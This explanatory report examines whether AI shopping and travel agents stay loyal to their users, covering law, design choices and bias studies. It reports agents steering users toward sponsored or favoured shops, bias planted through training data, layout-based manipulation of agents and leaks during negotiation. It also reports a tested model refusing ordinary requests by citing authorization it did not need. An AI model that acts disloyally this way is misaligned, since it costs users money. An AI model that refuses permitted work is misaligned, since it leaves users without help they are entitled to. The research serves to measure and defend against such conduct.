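Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

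So disclosure can't replace a duty of loyalty. UK regulators reached a similar conclusion about human advisers and have banned most commissions on retail investment advice since the end of 2012. Disclosure is still worth requiring, because journalists and regulators can use it even if most travellers ignore it.

### What if the user wants something risky?

A duty of loyalty also doesn't settle whether an agent should do what its user asks or what is good for her. Suppose the traveller wants to save $90 by booking two separate tickets with only 45 minutes between flights. If she misses the second flight, a new ticket could cost her $400.

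Erickson thinks a fiduciary agent should be an adviser, not a moral authority. For instance, it should give information about vaping to someone who asks, but could mention the risks. Whether it should ever refuse depends on how severe and likely the harm is and whether it affects others. By that standard, the agent should warn the traveller about the connection and then book it if she still wants it.

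Lange's separate duty of good faith covers companies that are too sure of what is good for their users. If an agent's maker reprogrammed the agent to choose longer connections because most travellers would be better off, the maker would have no conflict of interest. But it would violate that duty by overriding a choice the traveller had made for herself, even if it was right about her interests.

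Often the agent has to guess what the user wants. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, notes that shoppers weigh price against factors such as quality, status and ethics, and that an honest wrong guess may be hard to distinguish from self-dealing. If the agent picks the $640 flight, its maker can always say the traveller seemed to prefer that airline. This is a good reason to ban the commission instead of trying to work out afterwards whether it affected the choice.

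### What about everyone else?

A perfectly loyal agent could be a nuisance to other people. It might reserve tables at four restaurants and cancel three at the last minute. Riedl and Desai say loyalty should stop where an action would break the law, but last-minute cancellations are usually legal.

Agency law protects the other party to a contract mainly through disclosure. If an agent doesn't reveal that he is acting for someone else, that party can hold him personally to the contract. Riedl and Desai argue that an AI agent should likewise reveal both that it is an AI and whom it represents. Restaurants could then refuse bots that resell reservations and still accept an agent booking for a real customer.

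The traditional rule about undisclosed principals gives Amazon only limited support in the dispute over Comet, because Amazon knows the principal (its own customer) but can't see the agent.

### What the law requires now

Professionals who are already fiduciaries keep their duties when they use AI, but no US federal law imposes a general duty of loyalty on the companies behind AI agents. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts will create one from existing agency law, under which principals are expected to control their agents directly. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its endorsement guidelines call for disclosing payments that affect a recommendation's credibility. The FTC hasn't made clear how this authority or the guidelines apply to AI agents.

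The closest thing to a fiduciary law for agents is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026. In July it was before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and it doesn't appear to have advanced since. The bill would require large platforms to admit agents, and would require the agents' makers to register with the FTC and accept duties to their users, including loyalty.

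Warner's June discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), shows how this might work, though the introduced version may differ. Platforms with more than 50 million US customers could charge agents fees, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. Amazon therefore probably couldn't charge for the $6.27 it loses when an agent skips a sponsored kettle. The draft also covers people who run an agent only for themselves, and would let the FTC accept self-attested registrations, so the student who writes her own agent might get access without an expensive licence.

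An agent would have to protect its user's data, act with reasonable care, follow the user's directions and keep records that the user can see. It couldn't use the user's data for advertising. Users couldn't waive any of these duties, so a company couldn't remove them by having users tick a checkbox.

The draft is stricter in that respect than ordinary fiduciary law, which usually allows informed consent, but it is weaker in others. It prohibits conduct that will "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", which seems to require some harm to the user. The maker that earned $30 on the best available flight would probably comply. The list of duties also doesn't explicitly require anyone to disclose commissions. The draft defines the "custodial user agent" as software, which can't earn a commission. A court would presumably read the phrase to include the company behind the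 software, but the bill would be clearer if it named the maker and its sponsors.

The ban on waivers could also cause trouble for the traveller with the tight connection. The draft prohibits reasonably foreseeable harm to the user even if she consents, so a cautious company might have its agent refuse the booking.

Enforcement would be difficult. Few people would sue over a $40 overcharge, even if they discovered it. The draft helps by requiring the FTC to count each affected user as a separate violation when it sets a fine. But Goodman warns that nobody can yet produce reliable records of why an agent made a choice. She also notes that the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president fire the heads of independent agencies, which makes the FTC a more political body to put in charge of registration.

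Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser, as Comet does, or settle who pays when an agent misunderstands its instructions. Someone who asks for "a good hotel in New York" could be charged much more than she expected.

Other proposals focus on safety. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would restrict the use of chat logs for advertising, treat chatbots as products and make their providers liable for injuries even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). But overpaying for a trip by $40 isn't an injury in the ordinary sense. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, mostly about disclosing that the user is talking to an AI, protecting children, responding to crises and preventing false claims of professional licences, as *What 12 State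 ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains.

Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have been drafting a separate bill that would give AI companies a duty of care. A duty of care can require a company to test its agent properly without banning commissions. The draft would also override state AI laws and, depending on its wording, could stop states from creating their own duty of loyalty.

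## Which agent designs stay loyal and keep their access?

Until the law requires agents to be loyal to their users, their loyalty will depend mostly on how companies design them and how those companies make money. The same choices affect whether platforms let the agents in, and some make an agent more loyal but more likely to be blocked, or the reverse.

### The case for agent advocates

Kapoor and colleagues want developers to build "agent advocates", which act only for their users, before platform agents become the norm. They expect platform agents to dominate unless developers do this. The big platform companies already have the users, data on how those users work, and billions of dollars in AI spending to recoup. They can also buy or undercut smaller rivals, and newer companies such as OpenAI want to become platforms themselves. After a few years, a platform agent would have so much information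 about its user that switching to another agent would mean starting over.

An advocate could read a platform's pages and pass on only what its user wants, combine feeds from several social networks, or run a group chat across rival messaging apps. It could also read a paywalled article, decide whether it was worth the price, and provably forget it if it wasn't. To make this possible, Kapoor and colleagues call for open models, affordable computing, common standards for identifying agents and checking their transactions, and competition rules that stop platforms from blocking them.

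They also explain why the idea might fail. Nobody can yet guarantee that a model will follow its user's interests, and they doubted in 2025 that good agents would soon run on people's own devices. A company that builds advocates has the same profit motive as a platform company and could stop acting for users. Earlier attempts to decentralise technology have often failed. They reply that agents can work across networks, so users don't have to persuade their friends to move, and that companies can build them without any platform's permission.

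The worry about incentives looks justified after Honey and Avast. Open code partly addresses it, because users can keep their own version if the maker changes course. Meta didn't need permission to build Muse, but Amazon blocked it within weeks, which weakens the argument that developers don't need to ask. Amazon loses when an agent skips a sponsored product, so it has a reason to resist. This also conflicts with Kapoor and colleagues' description of advocates as a "pareto improvement", which means that some people gain and nobody loses.

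### Device or cloud?

An agent that runs on the user's device can keep passwords and browsing history there. This makes the agent more loyal only if it also makes its decisions on the device, which Comet doesn't do. For people without powerful hardware, Kapoor and colleagues suggest an encrypted private cloud where the user still controls the data.

Running the agent on the user's device also helps it keep access. Its requests come from the user's own connection, and the Ninth Circuit treats the user as the one who accesses the site. The platform can still suspend the user's account.

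Ad blockers survived because they change a page after it reaches the user's device. Beeper Mini also ran on users' devices, but Apple could cut it off because every message had to pass through Apple's servers. An agent that compares public prices is more like an ad blocker, while one that places orders is more like Beeper Mini.

### Who pays?

In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) tried to measure how much commissions steer travellers. One language model, told it was selling for commission, wrote messages recommending holiday packages, while a plain template gave only the facts. A second model played the traveller and read both versions, and a fixed formula converted its impressions into a yes or no. The sales messages produced 7.7 more acceptances per 100 cases than the template.

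That figure is probably too high for ordinary bookings, because Liu used cases where the traveller was close to the borderline. No real travellers took part, and some of the effect may also come from sales language in general, since the template had none.

A subscription removes the maker's need for commissions, but Avast showed that the temptation remained. If an agent saves $4.80 on each purchase of about the price of a kettle, an assumed fee of $10 a month is worth paying only for someone who makes more than two such purchases a month. Finding one $600 flight instead of a $1,350 flight would save enough to cover the fee for six years.

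Charging users a subscription does little to help an agent keep its access to a platform. If the agent's maker compensated Amazon for the $6.27 it loses when the agent skips a sponsored kettle, and passed that cost on to the shopper, the shopper would lose more than the $4.80 they saved and would be better off buying the sponsored kettle. Agents funded by ads or commissions can offer the platform more, because they can show its sponsored products, but doing so is also how they become disloyal to users. Adblock Plus made a milder version of this bargain with its Acceptable Ads program.

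### Open or closed?

If a company published its agent's instructions, outsiders could spot the hidden conflicts that Riedl and Desai warn about. They could also copy and improve the instructions, as they do with EasyList. But the instructions wouldn't reveal preferences the model picked up in training.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that all 12 models tested favoured some companies over others, without any sponsor. The study compared items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the search results. Every model favoured Walmart and ten favoured Booking.com, but only two favoured Target and half avoided Expedia.

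These preferences can leave users with a worse item. Song and colleagues also compared pairs of items in which only one met an extra requirement. When the model picked just one of the two, it picked the worse item 68% of the time if that item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, and 2% of the time if the sites were reversed.

To create a preference from scratch, they then trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products from made-up shops, always rewarding the better product. In one version, the better product came from a particular shop 80% of the time. After that training, the models chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time even when both products were equally good. A company could therefore bias an agent through its choice of training examples, even if every instruction in the published prompt were fair.

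Downloading an open model doesn't guarantee a loyal agent. The ten open-weight models in the flight test by Maier and colleagues recommended the sponsor's expensive flight nearly half the time. But an open model stays the same until its user changes it, and outsiders can retrain it to reduce a bias. When Song and colleagues trained models on balanced examples, an existing preference for Amazon over three rivals almost disappeared.

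Openness does less to help an agent keep its access. A platform can read an open agent's code and look for ways to detect it, as publishers do with filter lists. The platform also has no single company to hold responsible if something goes wrong, though this may also leave it without a single company to sue if it wants to block the agent. Kapoor and colleagues warn that Meta and Google might use the licences on their open models to stop people from building agents that take revenue from their platforms.

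### What should the default be?

Acceptable Ads reached hundreds of millions of people because it was on by default. Most users will probably keep their agent's default settings too. Few will know to tell it to ignore sponsors, an instruction that worked well in the flight test, so the maker should build it in. A loyal agent should also leave out harmful products such as payday loans unless the user asks for them.

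Default instructions don't fully stop a shop's page design from influencing an agent. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2025 in a mock shop. Telling the models to ignore a product's position on the page made little difference. Telling them to put price first made them rely less on the shop's badges, but position still affected their choices.

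If a platform requires agents to show sponsored products in return for access, a reasonable compromise would be to consider those products and rank them on their merits.

### Should the agent identify itself?

Identifying an agent makes its maker easier to hold accountable, but it also makes the agent easier for platforms to exclude, as happened to third-party Twitter clients and ChatGPT-User. Muse was excluded even though it hid its identity.

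Identifying an agent can also make it easier to manipulate. In the mock shop, GPT-4.1 strongly favoured products in the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the two middle columns. Claude chose a product in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time, and would choose it about five times as often in the middle of the top row. A platform that knew which model was shopping could put its most profitable products where that model was most likely to choose them.

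Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials that certify an agent and link it, probably anonymously, to someone responsible for it. This is a good idea, but they would also include the agent's underlying architecture, which might help a platform steer it. A shop needs to know that an agent meets a security standard and whom to contact about problems, but not which model the agent uses.

### Labels outside the answer

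Pouryousef and colleagues want the user's app, rather than the model, to label ads in MCP results. They think an ad should disclose five facts, such as who is paying. Ads in structured data disclosed three of these on average, while ads marked only in the text disclosed about one. Part of that gap is automatic, because a structured field counts as both a label and a separation from ordinary results.

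People mostly fail to notice persuasion. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only 22% of those who talked to the openly persuasive model reported any bias, though about 80% of the books named by those who did were sponsored. A visible label might alert more people, even if it doesn't change many choices. Acceptable Ads also has labelling rules, but many of the ads it allows are still misleading.

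Labels may help with access because the platform's paid listings stay visible, but they seem to have little effect on agents. In the mock shop, a "Sponsored" tag cut a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to about 8% or 9%. An "Overall Pick" badge, which the shop itself awards to products, raised that chance to between 20% and 43%. A platform that loses ad sales because of agents could use its own endorsements to steer them.

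### Switch the sponsor

A simple experiment can test whether payment affects an agent's choices:

1. Find two kettles that suit the request equally well.
2. Tell the agent's system that kettle A's seller is the sponsor, and record which kettle it recommends.
3. Repeat the request with kettle B's seller as the sponsor, keeping everything else the same.
4. Do this with many pairs of products, and swap their positions in half the trials.
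5. Compare how often the agent picks A when A is sponsored with how often it picks A when B is.

A loyal agent would pick A equally often in both arms, regardless of the sponsor. It may still favor A for some other reason.

Small biases take many trials to detect. Suppose the agent picks A 50% of the time in one arm and 55% in the other. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. These choices give the 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

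`n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.55 − 0.50)²`

`n = 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,560`

The test therefore needs about 1,560 trials per arm, or 3,120 in total. At an assumed 10 cents a trial, it would cost $312. If sponsorship raises a kettle's chance of being picked from 50% to 55%, the agent picks A 55% of the time in the arm where A is sponsored and 45% in the arm where B is. This 10-point gap is twice as large, so about 390 trials per arm are enough.

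The formula treats trials as independent. Asking about the same two kettles 1,560 times would mostly measure how the agent chooses between those two, so testers need many different pairs.

When Liu used a second model as the traveller, the sales messages produced a net five extra acceptances in 143 cases. Even if no case had gone the other way, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.06, just short of significance. Liu then extended the sample to 270 cases and found eight changes, all in the same direction, for a p-value of 0.008. This evidence is weaker than if the larger sample had been planned from the start, because Liu added cases after the smaller one proved inconclusive.

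Song and colleagues ran the closest existing version of the switching test, but they swapped shop names instead of sponsors. They kept the descriptions the same and showed each pair in both orders. In shopping, the same item did 19 to 65 percentage points better under a favoured shop's name, depending on the model. A similar experiment with sponsors should be feasible.

The agent's settings need to stay fixed too. In a study of 7,000 shopping sessions, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that position affected the final choice mainly when models used less reasoning effort. Updates can also change the result, so it may not apply to the agent people use a few months later. Allouah and colleagues saw one Gemini model switch from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top row between its preview and its official release.

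### What the test would miss

An agent that searches only shops that pay commission could pass this test without showing its user the best kettle. To check for this, testers could list a cheaper kettle at a shop that pays no commission and see whether the agent finds it.

The test is also hard to run on a finished product, because outsiders can't normally change who pays the agent's maker. A regulator could require the maker to run the test, or researchers could open two identical shops and buy ads for only one.

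Agents that negotiate can betray their users even when no sponsor is involved. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On? (2026)* gives the example of an agent selling a used car. It could cost the seller money by telling the buyer the seller's minimum price, giving in when the buyer threatens to walk away, or merely mentioning that the seller seems "pretty motivated".

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns an agent's duties into events that a computer can check, such as accepting a price worse than the user's limit or revealing a secret. It doesn't count reaching a deal as evidence of loyalty, because sometimes the right result is no deal. *Loyal Agents* (2026), which defines loyalty as protecting the user's information, found that training agents against opponents improved loyalty more than general ability or ordinary alignment training did. That is encouraging, but an agent that protects the user's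 information could still favor a sponsor's products in its recommendations.

### The Loyal Agents project

The paper shares its name with a project run by Stanford University and Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* page describes plans for a neutral service that rates agents and a way to give agents permissions that users can withdraw. Another part of the project, the Human Context Protocol, would connect AI assistants to a separate store of the user's information. This could make it easier for users to leave an agent that has spent years learning their preferences.

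According to Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*, people from Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa attended the project's second workshop. Consumer Reports has also built an AI adviser, AskCR, which draws on its product tests and which it describes as free from commercial influence (Consumer Reports' *Reflections from the Conference Board AI Leadership Summit*).

The main published results are in *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report that the Stanford side commissioned. Greenwood gave GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI model, a written contract of duties and a file with the user's spending limits and approved shops. Judged by another model, GPT-4o mini passed 33 of 40 consumer cases and all seven business cases.

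All seven failures were refusals of reasonable requests, which made the model unhelpful but not disloyal to its user. It refused to estimate what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, citing a lack of authorization, although the user's limits applied only to purchases. It refused to recommend a restaurant for the same reason.

These results provide little evidence about conflicts of interest. Only three cases tested them, and the model passed all three, but a true pass rate as low as about 30% could produce the same result. A fourth case required the answer to disclose a commission but contained no sign of one, and an earlier version of the software had counted it as a pass. Greenwood also had no Loyal Agents prototype to test, so the results don't show whether the project can build a loyal agent.

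In April 2026 he found that none of the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok included a duty of loyalty. He suggests that companies building agents on these models promise specific duties in their own contracts. Some legal software companies already accept limited duties as agents of law firms, because the firms need to keep their communications with clients confidential.

Consumer Reports has also discussed a trustmark for loyal agents with the GliaNet Alliance. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* says participants disagreed about whether to have one standard or three levels, and considered several possible certifiers. A certifier that depends on fees from the agents' makers could become as lenient as the affiliate networks that policed Honey.

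### Three complete designs

The table combines these choices into three designs. The first runs an open model and open code on the user's computer. The second runs in its maker's cloud, charges a subscription, takes no commissions and identifies itself. The third, such as Alibaba's Qwen assistant on Taobao, belongs to a platform and earns money from the platform's sales and ads.

The local agent looks best for comparing prices on public pages, where it needs no account and is hard to exclude. The subscription agent would suit most people better for buying things, provided that shops offer it limited tokens and outsiders test it regularly. The platform agent is convenient for someone who has already decided to buy from that platform, but a poor guide to whether they should. These are judgments based on the historical cases and experiments, since nobody has tested the three designs side by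 side.

| | Local open-source agent | Subscription cloud agent | Platform agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capture by sponsors or the maker** | Low. Nobody earns money from its choices, and users can change the code. The model may still favour some shops. | Moderate. Users pay for it, but the maker could start taking commissions later. | High. Its owner profits from steering users. |
| **Exclusion by platforms** | Low on public pages, moderate for purchases. A platform can suspend the user's account. | High unless the platform agrees to admit it, because it is easy to recognise and block. | Very low on its owner's platform, but high on rivals' platforms. |
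| **Security** | Passwords stay at home, but users have to install updates, and hidden instructions can still trick the agent. | A professional team can fix flaws quickly, but stored logins attract thieves. Limited tokens would reduce the risk. | It needs no outside login on its owner's platform. Hidden instructions remain a risk, and the owner sees everything. |
| **Cost to the user** | A capable computer and time to set it up, but no fee. | A monthly fee, which may exceed the savings for people who buy little. | Usually no fee, but possibly higher prices and worse choices. |
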